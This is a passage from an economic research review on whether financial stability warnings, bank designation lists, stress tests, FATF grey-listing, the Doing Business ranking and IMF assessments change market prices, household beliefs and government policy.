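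Before the crisis began, shares did worse than expected over the 25 days after 61% of pessimistic reports, significantly more than half. This is some of the best evidence in the study that investors can respond to a pessimistic report in good times. But the average fall of 1.06% was not statistically significant, and the published article's conclusion that pessimistic reports had no effect fairly summarizes the averages.

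### Newer evidence from the Bank of England

The Bank of England provides a stricter test because, for most of the 2010s, it published its Financial Stability Report alongside decisions from a committee with real powers. *Have FSRs got news for you?* (Harris, Karadotchev and colleagues, 2019) examined share prices and credit default swap spreads for 73 British banks and other financial firms, and found no abnormal returns, on average, when the Bank published a report.

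In a blog post on the same research, also called *Have FSRs got news for you?*, Sowerbutts, Karadotchev and colleagues (2019) compared returns on financial shares after 16 reports published between December 2010 and June 2018 with returns on randomly chosen placebo days. After 15 of the 16 reports, returns were within the middle 90% of placebo returns. Chance alone would put one or two reports outside that range. The exception was the July 2016 report, published shortly after the vote to leave the EU had changed how bank shares moved with the rest of the market.

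Another report came out in late 2011, on the same day that the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of England announced measures to help banks borrow dollars. Bank shares rose, and a researcher could mistakenly attribute the rise to the report.

Sixteen reports are enough to rule out a large effect, but not a small one. If each report had shifted financial shares by one standard deviation of their normal variation, a result as weak as this one would occur only about one time in 20. If the shift had been half a standard deviation, it would occur about three times in 10. The study also compared financial shares with those of other British companies, so it could miss the effect of a report that worried investors about the whole economy.

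Sowerbutts and colleagues thought investors had probably anticipated much of the content. When the Bank raised the countercyclical capital buffer to 0.5% in 2017, it said it expected to raise it to 1% in November, so that increase could hardly have surprised anyone when it came. They also found tentative evidence that the previous report and changes in the economy could predict a report's tone. Other explanations are that investors need more than a few days to understand complicated policies, or that the consequences are too diffuse to appear in share prices.

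Jbir's *Does financial stability communication affect financial asset prices?* studied the same central bank, with less reassuring results. On average, the Bank's announcements between 2013 and 2018 preceded negative abnormal returns for banks and other financial firms. However, abnormal returns were positive before the Brexit referendum and negative after it. The referendum also disrupted the normal relationship between banks and the market, so some of the negative returns may reflect Brexit rather than the announcements.

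Jbir also measured how much the Bank was communicating about its macroprudential decisions. The tone of an announcement had a significant negative effect only when that measure was above average. This suggests that investors care about official concern mainly when it may lead to action, though one central bank over six years is limited evidence.

### The ESRB's warning of September 2022

The ESRB's general warning should, in principle, be the easiest of its warnings to study, because it concerned the whole financial system and the Board published it only seven days after adopting it. The ESRB warned that the probability of extreme outcomes had risen significantly since the start of 2022 and that geopolitical events had made matters worse.

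The ESRB adopted its warning on 22 September and published it on 29 September. The week in between was among the worst in the history of the British bond market. On 23 September, the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and the prices of its bonds fell sharply. Pension funds that had borrowed to invest in them had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England began buying bonds on 28 September.

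Measuring from 22 September would capture any reaction to a leak of the text, but also the whole British crisis. Starting on 29 September would exclude most of the crisis but miss any reaction to a leak. Even then, investors were still working out what the Bank of England's rescue meant. Relief at the rescue could hide a fall caused by the warning, while continued selling from the crisis could be mistaken for an effect of the warning.

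Comparing European banks with American ones would not solve the problem, because the British crisis could have affected the two groups differently. The turmoil also made ordinary price movements larger. If the abnormal return on European bank shares usually has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a one-day fall of about 2% would stand out, but if turmoil doubles the standard deviation, the fall would have to be about 4%. A warning that mostly described dangers investors already knew about is unlikely to have had so large an effect.

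Another difficulty is that the ESRB published the housing warnings on only three dates. Anything else that moved European bank shares on the day of the 2016 warnings affected the results for all eight countries. A study could remove the effect of most shared shocks by comparing banks with many mortgages to other banks in the same country, but it would still miss anything investors had learned before publication.

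### Official lists of important banks

Markets have responded more clearly when officials named individual banks and the naming had regulatory consequences. One example is the EU's list of "other systemically important institutions", banks whose failure could damage the economy of a single country. When the first list came out in 2016, national authorities could require these banks to hold an extra capital buffer of up to 2% of their risk-weighted assets.

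Andrieș, Nistor and colleagues (2019), in *On Becoming an O-SII (“Other Systemically Important Institution”)*, studied the effects of the first official list of these institutions, which the European Banking Authority published on 25 April 2016. Most of the 173 institutions listed had no publicly traded shares, so the main analysis covered 54. Their shares fell that day but recovered within a few days, leaving shareholders better off.

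The price of insurance on the banks' debt followed a similar pattern, rising when the list came out and falling the next day. This insurance, called a credit default swap (CDS), pays out if a borrower defaults, and its yearly price is called the spread. At a spread of 1%, insuring €10 million of a bank's debt costs €100,000 a year.

Andrieș and colleagues interpreted the first reaction as stigma, since investors expected extra capital and closer supervision to reduce profits. They attributed the recovery to the belief that governments would rescue a bank they had called important enough to endanger the economy, which would make its shares more attractive.

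Two problems weaken the evidence for this sequence. All 54 banks appeared on the list on the same day, so other news about European banks could have caused the fall and recovery. Most national authorities had also chosen their banks before the official list came out, and it matched their choices, so investors could learn little from it except that the authorities had not changed their minds.

A comparison between the banks is more persuasive. Shares fell further on the day if supervisors had selected the bank by their own judgement rather than by a numerical formula. Investors can work out a formula's result from public data but cannot easily predict a supervisor's judgement, so one would expect them to learn more from selections made by judgement. In the longer run, shares gained more in the banks selected by judgement and in those with less capital. The larger gain among banks with less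 capital fits the rescue explanation, because these banks are more likely to need help. Andrieș and colleagues also cite Bekaert and Breckenfelder, who found that shares in listed banks fell relative to those in other banks after the separate national announcements.

Every year since November 2011, the Financial Stability Board has published a list of global systemically important banks, whose failure could disrupt the world's financial system. These banks face higher capital requirements, stricter supervision and special plans for dealing with their failure. These measures are meant to make rescues unnecessary, but the list might instead convince investors that governments will never let these banks fail.

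*Do CDS markets care about the G-SIB status?* (Bellia, Heynderickx and colleagues, 2020) covers 46 European banks and the G-SIB lists published up to 2017, plus two unofficial lists that the *Financial Times* published in 2009 and 2010. In the early years, CDS spreads moved less for banks on the lists than for others, which suggests that investors treated the two groups differently. Later reactions were mixed. The researchers suspected that the later lists contained less news because few banks joined or left each year.

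Bellia and colleagues review earlier studies that also found reactions a regulator might not want. Bongini and colleagues found that European banks' shares rose abnormally in July 2011, when regulators published their method for choosing the banks. Shares rose both for banks on the unofficial list and for other banks, so investors may have taken the announcement as a sign that European governments were willing to support banks in general. Moenninghoff and colleagues studied about 300 large banks and found that many announcements of tighter regulation lowered share prices, but that the official list of names partly offset the fall. By contrast, Abreu and Gulamhussen found no abnormal returns after the list appeared, according to Andrieș and colleagues.

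Naming a bank may therefore push its share price in opposite directions. Investors learn that the bank will face tighter rules, which is usually bad for shareholders, and that the government may protect it, which is good for them. An ESRB warning about a country's housing market gives investors neither piece of information about a particular bank. It would probably affect bank shares less, so a small reaction would not show that investors had dismissed the warning.

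Bobiceanu, Nistor and Ongena found in *Banks’ Stock Market Reaction To Prudential Policy Announcements* that bank shares did worse than expected when authorities relaxed requirements during the COVID-19 crisis. Lower requirements normally make it cheaper for banks to lend, so investors may have concluded that the authorities were worried about the banks. Share prices may also fall after a warning for this reason, which makes it hard to infer from the fall that investors expect tighter policy.

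### Stress tests

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a severe recession or market crash. When regulators publish the results for each bank, investors get information they could not easily calculate themselves. A bank with a poor result may also face limits on payments to shareholders or pressure to raise new capital.

*Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* covers 12 tests in the United States and the EU between 2010 and 2018. Shares in banks that passed did better than expected and their CDS spreads fell, while shares in banks that failed dropped sharply and their spreads rose. These opposite movements within the same test are consistent with the results containing new information, and a shock to the whole banking sector could not easily explain them. Markets also reacted strongly when regulators announced the tests, before anyone knew the results.

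In 2014 the ECB examined the euro area's largest banks before it became their supervisor. In *Market reactions to the implementation of the Banking Union in Europe*, Pancotto and colleagues (2019) found that CDS spreads fell and share prices rose around events in this review. They also found that announcements about the new supervisory system and the new rules for failing banks raised spreads and lowered share prices. Investors apparently welcomed the review more than the new regime.

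Sahin and de Haan found that the same review had only limited effects on the shares and CDS spreads of 14 banks, according to Andrieș and colleagues. Breckenfelder and Schwab, however, found that the review contained significant new information and that bank shares fell in the euro area's financially stressed countries. Some of the risk also spread to the governments of other euro area countries. An average across banks can therefore hide losses for the weakest banks, the ones a regulator most wants investors to examine.

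These results show that investors respond to official information about risk when it is new and specific to a bank. They do not show how much of the reaction came from the information itself, because a bank that fails a stress test also faces demands from the regulator. An ESRB housing warning compares countries, largely using data that investors already have, and identifies no bank that must raise capital. Stress tests are therefore a poor guide to the size of a warning's effect, although they suggest that an authority could attract more attention by publishing new figures on which banks are most exposed.

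### Credit ratings

A warning could also affect borrowing costs through credit ratings, which are agencies' opinions of how likely a government or company is to repay its debts. Some investors may hold only bonds above a certain rating, so a downgrade can make borrowing more expensive even if most investors never read the warning that contributed to it.

Research on global systemically important banks offers some indirect evidence. Rating agencies may rate a large bank more highly than its own finances justify because they expect the government to rescue it. If the official lists of these banks and the rules attached to them had convinced agencies that rescues were less likely, this uplift should have shrunk more for listed banks than for others. Bellia and colleagues report that Schich and Toader found no evidence that it did.

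That finding doesn't show whether rating agencies respond to an ESRB warning about a country. The idea that they would is an inference from how ratings work. Agencies want to know about dangers to banks and public finances, and the ESRB can compare housing markets across Europe. But agencies also study house prices, household debt and bank capital themselves, so they may have accounted for the danger before the ESRB published its warning.

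The strongest evidence that an ESRB warning affected a credit rating would be a rating agency citing the warning as a reason for a downgrade or a change in outlook. A mention in the agency's commentary would show only that its analysts had read the warning. A downgrade soon after the warning would not be enough, because rising household debt could have prompted both.

Ratings could also rise after a successful warning. If a government responded by limiting risky mortgages, an agency might conclude that the country's banks had become safer. A count of downgrades would exclude these upgrades, and an average of all rating changes could be near zero even if agencies had taken every warning seriously.

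## Randomised experiments: how people react to a central bank's warning

An experiment shows more reliably than market prices do what would have happened without a warning, because researchers choose at random who reads it. Readers and non-readers are then alike on average in wealth, knowledge and mood, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the warning.

Economists at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, ran the experiment closest to this subject. In *Toothless tiger with claws*, Beutel, Metiu and Stockerl (2021) gave randomly chosen participants a central bank warning about financial stability. Those who received it thought a financial crisis was more likely, wanted fewer risky assets and put a smaller share of their savings in riskier banks than those who did not.

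The first result is weak evidence on its own, because people who have just read about a danger may be repeating what they read. The other two matter more because they concern decisions. Together they are the most direct evidence that an official warning can change what people want to do with their money.

### Why people wanted fewer risky assets

Economists often judge a risky investment by its Sharpe ratio, which is its expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its return. People who read the warning expected lower returns and saw a greater risk of losses, which affected both parts of the ratio. Beutel and colleagues attribute the fall in demand to the resulting drop in the ratio.

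A standard theory of investment, the Merton model, shows how far such a change in beliefs could alter a portfolio. In the model, the share of wealth that a person puts into risky assets is

(expected return − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of the return)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The invented figures below assume a safe return of 1% and a risk aversion of 2.5.

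| Invented figures | Expected return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Share in risky assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 6% | 20% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Only the expected return changes | 5% | 20% | 0.20 | 40% |
| Only the perceived risk changes | 6% | 22% | 0.23 | 41% |
| Both change | 5% | 22% | 0.18 | 33% |

Neither change in beliefs is large, but together they reduce the share in risky assets by a third. Beutel later ran another experiment with the economist Michael Weber, in which people divided a hypothetical portfolio. When their beliefs changed, they adjusted the portfolio about as much as the Merton model implies.

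People seem to respond less when real money is at stake. *Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash* (2020) compared investors' survey answers with their trades during the crash of early 2020. Their beliefs were related to their holdings and trades, but earlier research the paper cites found a weaker link than models without trading costs or other obstacles predict. Some people who expect a loss still don't get round to selling. A hypothetical choice may therefore show the correct direction of a warning's effect but exaggerate its size.

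Beutel and Stockerl have since found that households change their portfolios only when they come to see extreme events as more likely. If so, a warning should affect households more than reassurance does. Share prices seemed to respond more to reassurance, with the clearest gains following optimistic reports. Both findings could be right, because professional investors may already know the bad news that surprises households.

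When some investors sell, others must buy, so a warning can move risk from one investor to another without reducing it. Beutel has also studied trades in European share and interest rate markets, where dealer banks absorb nearly all of the net daily buying and selling by asset managers. If a warning frightened fund managers into selling, banks could therefore end up with more of the risk at first.

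### Moving savings out of riskier banks

The deposit result could be good or bad for financial stability. If savers avoid riskier banks, those banks must pay more for their deposits or become safer, and a supervisor might welcome either. But savers can move money in minutes, while a bank may need years to make its mortgages safer.

Suppose a bank has €10 billion of deposits and keeps €1 billion in cash, with the rest in loans and long-term bonds. If savers withdraw 4% of their deposits after a warning, the bank can pay the €400 million from its cash. If they withdraw 12%, it needs €1.2 billion and must borrow or sell assets to raise the other €200 million. If it sells at a loss, the remaining savers have a stronger reason to withdraw than the warning gave them.

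An experiment could understate this danger because people see the warning one at a time. A public warning has extra force because every saver knows that others have seen it too.

The danger may also be smaller than the experiment suggests. EU rules protect deposits of up to €100,000 per person at each bank, so most households would lose nothing by staying. Savers who move anyway may not know about the protection or may not trust it. After an ESRB housing warning, savers would also have to work out for themselves which banks are riskier. But companies with large uninsured balances have more to lose and more expertise, so they would probably move first, and an experiment on households is a poor guide to what they would do.

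### What a message adds during a crisis

Metiu and Stockerl (2024), in *What moves households' expectations during a crisis*, tested how people respond when a crisis has already begun. They ran their experiment in a representative survey of German households between 14 and 21 April 2020, shortly after German shares had lost about 40% of their value within a month and the government had announced a partial lockdown. Participants first gave their expectations for the economy. Randomly chosen groups then read that experts predicted a deep recession, that experts were very uncertain, or that the government or the ECB had announced support for the economy. Everyone then gave their expectations again.

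The recession was probably already well known in Germany by then, but people who read the experts' forecast still lowered their own forecasts for economic growth and for their income, and became less certain of both. People who read that experts were uncertain also expected lower growth, and became less willing to buy cars and other expensive goods.

News of government and ECB support also made people gloomier. Metiu and Stockerl think people inferred that an economy needing so much help must be in serious trouble. The support may still have reassured them somewhat, since they lowered their growth forecasts by less than people who read the experts' prediction. Bank shares reacted in a similar way when authorities relaxed capital requirements during the pandemic. An authority that announces a remedy alongside a warning therefore can't count on the remedy to calm people.

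About half of the participants had already lost income or savings because of the pandemic. They were already more pessimistic, and reading about the recession or the uncertainty did not significantly change their expectations. It mainly changed the expectations of people who had lost nothing, and afterwards the two groups' growth forecasts were closer together. This supports the theory that a warning works by telling people something new, because it had the most effect on those with the least experience of the problem.

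None of the messages significantly changed people's expectations for share prices, house prices or unemployment. People may not know how a recession affects house prices, or may disagree about it. The result matters for the ESRB because it suggests that a general warning about the economy will not make people more cautious about housing. It also eases a common worry that participants in survey experiments guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. Participants trying to please would probably have lowered their forecasts for share and house prices as well.

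Whether a warning makes people's beliefs more accurate also depends on when it arrives. According to emlyon business school's *How perceptions of macroeconomic disaster frequency influence our financial decisions*, people tend to underestimate the chance of an economic disaster before one happens and exaggerate it afterwards. A warning during a boom would then correct their underestimate, while the same warning just after a crash could make them more fearful than the facts justify.

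### House prices, and whether effects last

Messages about house prices themselves do change what people expect. When researchers showed some people a high long-run forecast for house prices and others a low one, the first group expected growth of 6.1% a year and the second 4.7%. People moved their expectations about a third of the way towards the forecast they saw. The difference persisted in a follow-up survey four weeks later, so it is unlikely that they were merely repeating a number they had just read.

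The economists Kuang Pei, Carola Binder and Tang Li ran large online surveys in the United States between 2022 and 2025 to study how the Federal Reserve's communication affects beliefs about house prices. According to the University of Macau's summary of their work, what the Fed says and how it says it can matter as much as its decisions.

Metiu and Stockerl also found that, a month after their experiment, people who had read about the support measures expected higher inflation than others did. But a month is short compared with a housing boom. The ESRB warned governments about medium-term risks, and a household might take out a mortgage two years after reading the news. These experiments don't show that a single message would still affect that decision.

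Beliefs can also change again when the predicted event happens. *Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash* found that among investors who had thought a crash likely in February 2020, about half concluded after the crash that shares had become cheap enough to promise better returns. The other half expected prices to fall further. Even a warning that people believed could therefore lead some of them to buy and others to sell after prices fell.

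### Warnings that people have to notice

Participants in an experiment read the message because the survey shows it to them, but most people would never see it outside the experiment. In *What should we say, when we talk about financial stability*, Jansen (2025), an economist at the Dutch central bank, reviewed the evidence on how central banks talk to the public. He found very little research on messages about financial stability, apart from the Bundesbank experiment. He therefore drew on research about interest rates and inflation, where central banks struggle to reach people, make themselves understood and change what people believe or do.

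In a survey from a period of low inflation, more than a quarter of Dutch households were content not to know much about monetary policy. In another Dutch survey, only 36% of people correctly named financial stability as a responsibility of supervisors. Messages about monetary policy change people's inflation expectations in controlled experiments, but Jansen cites studies in which real announcements had no clear effect. The Bundesbank result may also not carry over to real announcements.

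Presenting a warning well can make it slightly more effective. The German Federal Government studied the official warning on information sheets for investment products and found that people would notice it more easily at the top of the first page, under the title. The warning led to more conservative investment choices, especially among people with poor financial knowledge. This is encouraging, but someone who picks up such a sheet is about to invest, while a potential reader of an ESRB warning usually has no decision to make that day.

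People may also read a warning, believe it and think it applies to somebody else. Bucher-Koenen, Fessler and Silgoner (2024), in *Households' risk perceptions, overplacement, and financial literacy*, use the term overplacement for people's tendency to rate their own chance of a bad event as lower than other people's. A couple could agree that their country's households borrow too much and still take out the largest mortgage their bank will give them. Researchers who asked the couple only about the probability of a national crisis would conclude that the warning had worked.

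Jansen suggests that central banks tell the public that financial crises are rare but very costly, and that it is worth preparing for them in calm times. The main aim would be trust and accountability rather than changing how people invest. This could still affect policy, because a government has less to fear from introducing mortgage limits if it expects voters to understand the reason for them.

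Field experiments come closer to ordinary life than surveys do. Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2020), in *Betting on the House*, mailed letters about home price trends to 57,910 American homeowners who had put their homes up for sale, and varied the information at random. The owners were free to throw the letters away, and the stakes were real, since the homes were worth $34 billion in total. A central bank could test a warning the same way, by mailing it to randomly chosen households and comparing their later mortgages with those of households that received no letter.

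### From households to ministers

Ministers who receive ESRB warnings may not react as households did in the experiments, because the messages had the most effect on people who knew least about the problem. A finance minister can consult staff economists and a central bank, and may already know what a warning contains, as the Dutch minister claimed to in 2016.

Acting on a warning is also harder for a minister, who has to upset voters, than for a saver, who can sell some shares and immediately feel safer. Even a large effect on households' beliefs would therefore be weak evidence about whether warnings overcome inaction bias.

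Lenders and companies fall between the two, because they make their own financial decisions, as households do, but have better information. Corgnet, Cornand and Gandré ran an experiment on economic disasters with both finance experts and laypeople, and rewarded accurate estimates of the risk (*Can Information Shape Macroeconomic Disaster Risk Perception and Stimulate Investment*). Menkhoff (2025) registered a trial that gives randomly chosen firms information about extreme economic risks to see whether they plan to invest less (*Macro Tail Risk Expectations*).

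There are too few finance ministers for a randomised experiment, and the ESRB could hardly withhold a warning from a country in danger for the sake of research. It could instead send a short summary of a published warning to a random half of Europe's smaller banks and later compare the two groups' mortgage terms. Every bank could already read the published warning, so the comparison would show only the effect of sending the summary, but it would show that effect on the people who decide how much households can borrow.

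## Naming and shaming of states by other international bodies

The ESRB has warned too few countries for a convincing statistical test, but other international bodies have criticised governments more often and in ways that are easier to study. Researchers call this naming and shaming: publicly identifying a poor performer to put pressure on it to change, whether through its reputation, investors or voters. The most studied example is a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

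### How the grey list works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body created by the G7, sets standards for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members and cannot legally bind any country. It sends a small team of experts to each country for about ten working days, and its members discuss the team's report at least 27 weeks later. A country with serious weaknesses may then go on the grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), such a country has committed to fix its weaknesses within an agreed time. FATF updates the list every February, June and October. It also keeps a blacklist, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and asks other countries to take stronger precautions with them.

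Grey-listing does not restrict any payment, so any financial cost to a country comes from foreign banks and investors choosing to stay away. In a talk on her book *The Bankers Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse explained why banks might do so. Regulators require banks to check risky customers more carefully, and in 2021 they imposed almost $2 billion in fines for failures in this area. But nobody agrees on how to measure a country's risk of money laundering, so banks use the FATF list as a guide.

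Governments encourage banks to act on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey list. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported that the US Treasury's financial crime unit had told American banks to consider FATF's position on listed countries when reviewing their procedures. Private banks impose the costs of grey-listing partly because their own regulators might punish them if they didn't.

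### How much money stays away

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated how much foreign money a country loses around the time of a listing. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies. FATF had grey-listed 28 of the 81.

Money might leave a listed country for reasons other than the listing, such as a worse credit rating or higher interest rates in the United States. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 variables that could represent such reasons, far too many for an ordinary regression. They used a machine learning method called lasso, which keeps the variables that best predict an outcome and drops the rest. They ran it once to predict capital inflows and again to predict grey-listing, then put every variable chosen in either step into an ordinary regression. A variable can distort the estimate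 only if it is related to both inflows and listing, so this procedure should catch the most important ones.

Although a listing imposes no restrictions, they found that inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP from three quarters before the listing to three quarters after it (95% confidence interval about 4.6% to 10.5%). For a country with an annual GDP of €100 billion, or €25 billion a quarter, the central estimate is a loss of €1.9 billion per quarter. During the global financial crisis, only about 25% of the quarterly declines in such countries were larger.

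The estimated fall in inflows is probably too large. Kida and Paetzold's quarterly plot shows inflows falling sharply around the listing and then recovering quickly. A longer window should therefore give a smaller average effect, because it includes more normal quarters. Instead, the estimate rose from 4.8% with one quarter on either side of the listing to 8.2% with four. Kida and Paetzold acknowledged that the longer window might be capturing other influences.

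Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found smaller losses with newer data from 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed. They used several methods, including the one just described. Their estimates of the fall in banking and capital inflows range from 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. One of their central estimates for capital inflows, 2.3%, would mean a fall of about €575 million a quarter for the €100 billion economy, less than a third of the earlier figure. The fall was more than twice as large in emerging and developing economies as in advanced ones.

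Lagarda and Verastegui also looked for a sudden drop when FATF publishes its decision. This would help separate the effect of publication from that of a country's existing problems, which banks may have known about for months. They found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP in the quarter of listing, but that quarter can include many weeks before publication. If FATF publishes a list on 19 June, as it did in 2026, more than 85% of the quarter is already over, so money that left in April would count as a response to the list.

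Their results also depend on the control variables. The fall in banking inflows was not statistically significant without controls, and it became clearer when they added US interest rates. This is puzzling because the regressions also included quarter effects, which should already have accounted for US interest rates. The regressions may not have removed shocks common to all countries as completely as intended.

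Earlier research was less consistent. Kida and Paetzold review studies by Kudrle, by Farias and de Almeida, by Balakina and colleagues, and by Collin and colleagues, as well as Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019).

| Study | Countries (grey-listed) | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens | Cross-border bank flows, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect |
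| Farias and de Almeida | 36 (7) | Foreign direct investment, 2000–2006 | Down 0.3 to 0.4 points of GDP |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126 (29) | Cross-border bank flows, 2000–2015 | No consistent effect on inflows; outflows rose |
| Collin and colleagues | All countries in the SWIFT payment network | Number of payments, 2004–2014 | Payments received down 7–10%; no consistent effect on payments sent |
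| Morse | 39 (10) | Bank inflows, 2010–2015 | Down 15–16% |

The studies that found little effect could still be right, since some tested a different system. FATF began its current form of listing in 2010, after Kudrle's data end. Morse studied the new system and found a large effect, but with only ten listed countries, a few unusual cases could account for much of it. Lagarda and Verastegui cite recent research showing that the estimated effect of FATF's lists depends on which countries are included and how listing is defined.

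Grey-listing probably reduces the money that enters a country through banks, especially in poorer countries. But the loss could be much smaller than 7.6% of GDP, or close to zero in many cases. Some of the missing money may arrive by informal routes or in cryptocurrency, neither of which these studies measure.

### From worried banks to new laws

The effect of the Financial Action Task Force's (FATF) listings on laws is easier to see. The number of countries with strong laws against financing terrorism rose from about 20 around 2009 to more than 100 six years later. Morse found that nearly all the countries FATF had listed adopted a strong law within five years, compared with about 25% of unlisted countries.

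She also said that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law. This fits the other figures if it refers to the chance of adopting one in any given month. If 75% of unlisted countries still have no strong law after 60 months, a monthly rate eight times as high would leave about 10% of listed countries without one (0.75 to the power of 8).

FATF does not choose countries at random, but its selection creates a different bias from the one in the ESRB's record. None of the countries that FATF went on to list had a strong law in 2009, while about 20% of the others did. The listed countries later overtook countries such as Germany and Brazil, although one might expect governments with such weak controls to be slow to reform. But they also had the most room to improve, and FATF was monitoring a plan that they had to complete to leave the list, so a country that wanted to leave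 for any reason would have had to change its laws.

Morse thinks lost business made governments act, though this is harder to establish. Banks seldom ask for stricter rules, but she describes bankers' associations lobbying their own governments for them because they expected foreign banks to charge more or cut them off. She also found that countries where cross-border banking mattered most changed their laws fastest. This is good evidence for her explanation, though such countries may also have more experienced regulators, which could explain the speed.

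Her two country examples are less clear. In the Philippines, lending from foreign banks changed little after the grey-listing and then fell sharply when FATF threatened a more serious listing. Remittance companies became important supporters of reform. Turkey's bank lending also fell, but FATF was threatening to suspend Turkey's membership at the same time. A government might change its laws to avoid the embarrassment of suspension even if its banks were unaffected.

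Governments may also act because they fear losses that never happen. A finance minister's belief that grey-listing will drive investors away can be enough to get a bill through parliament. A study that finds no fall in capital flows therefore doesn't contradict Morse's finding about laws. But governments might stop responding to the pressure once they learned that other listed countries had lost little.

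A new law does not show that crime has fallen. Morse said that terrorist attacks tended to fall after countries adopted strong laws, but that the laws might not be the cause. Morse also said that there are no good data on money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

The pressure can also do harm that FATF cannot easily undo. Some banks find it cheaper to leave a poor country altogether than to check its customers, and Morse said that Vanuatu and Nauru had for a time lost all their links to foreign banks. FATF has asked banks not to cut off whole countries, but banks decide for themselves. Lagarda and Verastegui found that after a country left the list, its inflows regained only 40% to 70% of what they had lost.

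### The Ease of Doing Business ranking

The World Bank put pressure on governments through its Doing Business reports, which ranked countries on the rules that small and medium-sized firms face when they open, operate and close. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the reports covered 133 countries in the 2004 edition and 190 in the 2020 edition. One of their stated aims was to motivate reform by comparing countries.

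In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) concluded from media coverage and data on national reforms that the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking had led governments to change their regulations, although the Bank had no mandate over them. In a survey experiment with professional investors, they found that the ranking affected how attractive investments seemed. They also traced how several government agencies in India worked together to improve the country's position.

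The experiment is the most convincing part because it tested the ranking's effect on investors directly. But it measured opinions, and an investor who thinks better of a country in a survey may still not invest there. The evidence on reforms has the same weakness as the ESRB's country records. A government that wants foreign investment may be planning to simplify its rules anyway and use the ranking to advertise the results.

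Many governments at least took the Doing Business ranking seriously. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group reports that Indonesia aimed for the top 40, Morocco for the top 50 and Russia for the top 20. Rwanda cited a specific Doing Business indicator in its national development strategy. It is hard to explain such targets unless the ranking influenced the governments that set them.

These targets also give governments a reason to game the ranking. Suppose a ministry can either shorten the official procedure for registering a company or stop officials from demanding bribes to complete it. If the ranking measures only the official procedure, only the first reform will improve the country's position, even if the second would help businesses more. A count of reforms would make the ranking look successful in either case.

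In 2020 the World Bank suspended its Doing Business reports after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the Bank to investigate, reported in 2021 that senior Bank officials had pressed staff to improve China's score in the 2018 edition. China ranked 78th, but would have ranked 85th without the changes. The Bank's chief executive at the time disputed the findings about her own role. The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021.

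This episode is evidence that governments cared about the ranking, since there would be little reason to manipulate it if they ignored it. It also shows how a ranking's influence can make it less accurate. The ESRB faces some of the same danger because it relies on national central banks for information. So far its warnings have put much less pressure on governments than the ranking did, which may have protected it.

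### The IMF's country assessments

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) assesses the economies of nearly all its members, usually once a year. Its staff meet officials, give advice and write a report, which most governments now allow the IMF to publish. A country that has not borrowed from the IMF doesn't have to follow the advice.

*Does Transparency Pay?* (Glennerster and Shin, 2008) found that spreads on emerging economies' government bonds fell significantly as these countries began to publish IMF reports and release better economic data. The spread is the extra interest that investors demand compared with a safe bond. The main objection is that governments can choose whether to publish, and those with good news have more reason to do so. Glennerster and Shin tried to deal with this by using the timing of the IMF's own reforms.

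Even if the estimate is right, it measures only the benefit of openness. Investors may charge a government less interest because it publishes its reports and still charge it more when a particular report is alarming. To find out whether shaming works, researchers would have to compare spreads after unexpectedly harsh reports with spreads after unexpectedly mild ones.

It is also hard to tell how often IMF advice causes governments to act. IMF staff discuss their views with officials before the report appears, so some of the advice, as with ESRB warnings, may describe policies that the government already intends to adopt. Advice that a government does not already favour is a better test of the IMF's influence. Finland is a discouraging example, because the IMF and the ESRB both supported giving its authorities the power to set repayment-based mortgage limits, but the authorities did not get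 that power quickly.

### Five features compared

The grey list seems to have changed laws more reliably than ESRB warnings have changed housing policy. The table compares the two, along with the ranking and the IMF's assessments, on five features that might explain the difference.

| Feature | FATF grey list | Doing Business ranking | IMF assessments | ESRB housing warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
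| Named target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated fix | Yes, an agreed plan | Mostly, through the indicators | Yes, as advice | Only hinted at |
| Visible way off the list | Yes | Partly, by rising in the ranking | No | No |
| Private actors who impose costs | Yes, though the size is disputed | Possibly investors | Possibly bond investors | None shown |
| Repeated assessment | Three updates a year | Yearly | Usually yearly | Occasional |

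ESRB housing warnings clearly have only one of the five features, a named target, and the two warnings to the whole EU do not name one. The ESRB follows up with countries it has warned, but not on a fixed schedule that voters or investors could track.

Bulgaria has been on FATF's grey list and has also received an ESRB warning about housing. In October 2026 FATF removed it from the list, together with Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. The Reuters article *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker 2026) presented the removal as confirmation that the countries had fixed their problems, and reported that FATF had put Vietnam on notice for slow reform. In June, FATF had removed Algeria and Namibia after successful visits by its experts (FATF 2026). A minister in any of the countries removed could point to the date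 of removal as evidence that the effort had succeeded. Bulgaria's government cannot get similar public recognition for responding to the housing warning, however well it responds.

A foreign bank can also be fined for dealing carelessly with a customer from a grey-listed country, whereas no regulator will fine a bank for ignoring an ESRB warning about another country's mortgages. Investors might still demand higher interest from the warned country's banks, but only if the warning changed their view of the risk.

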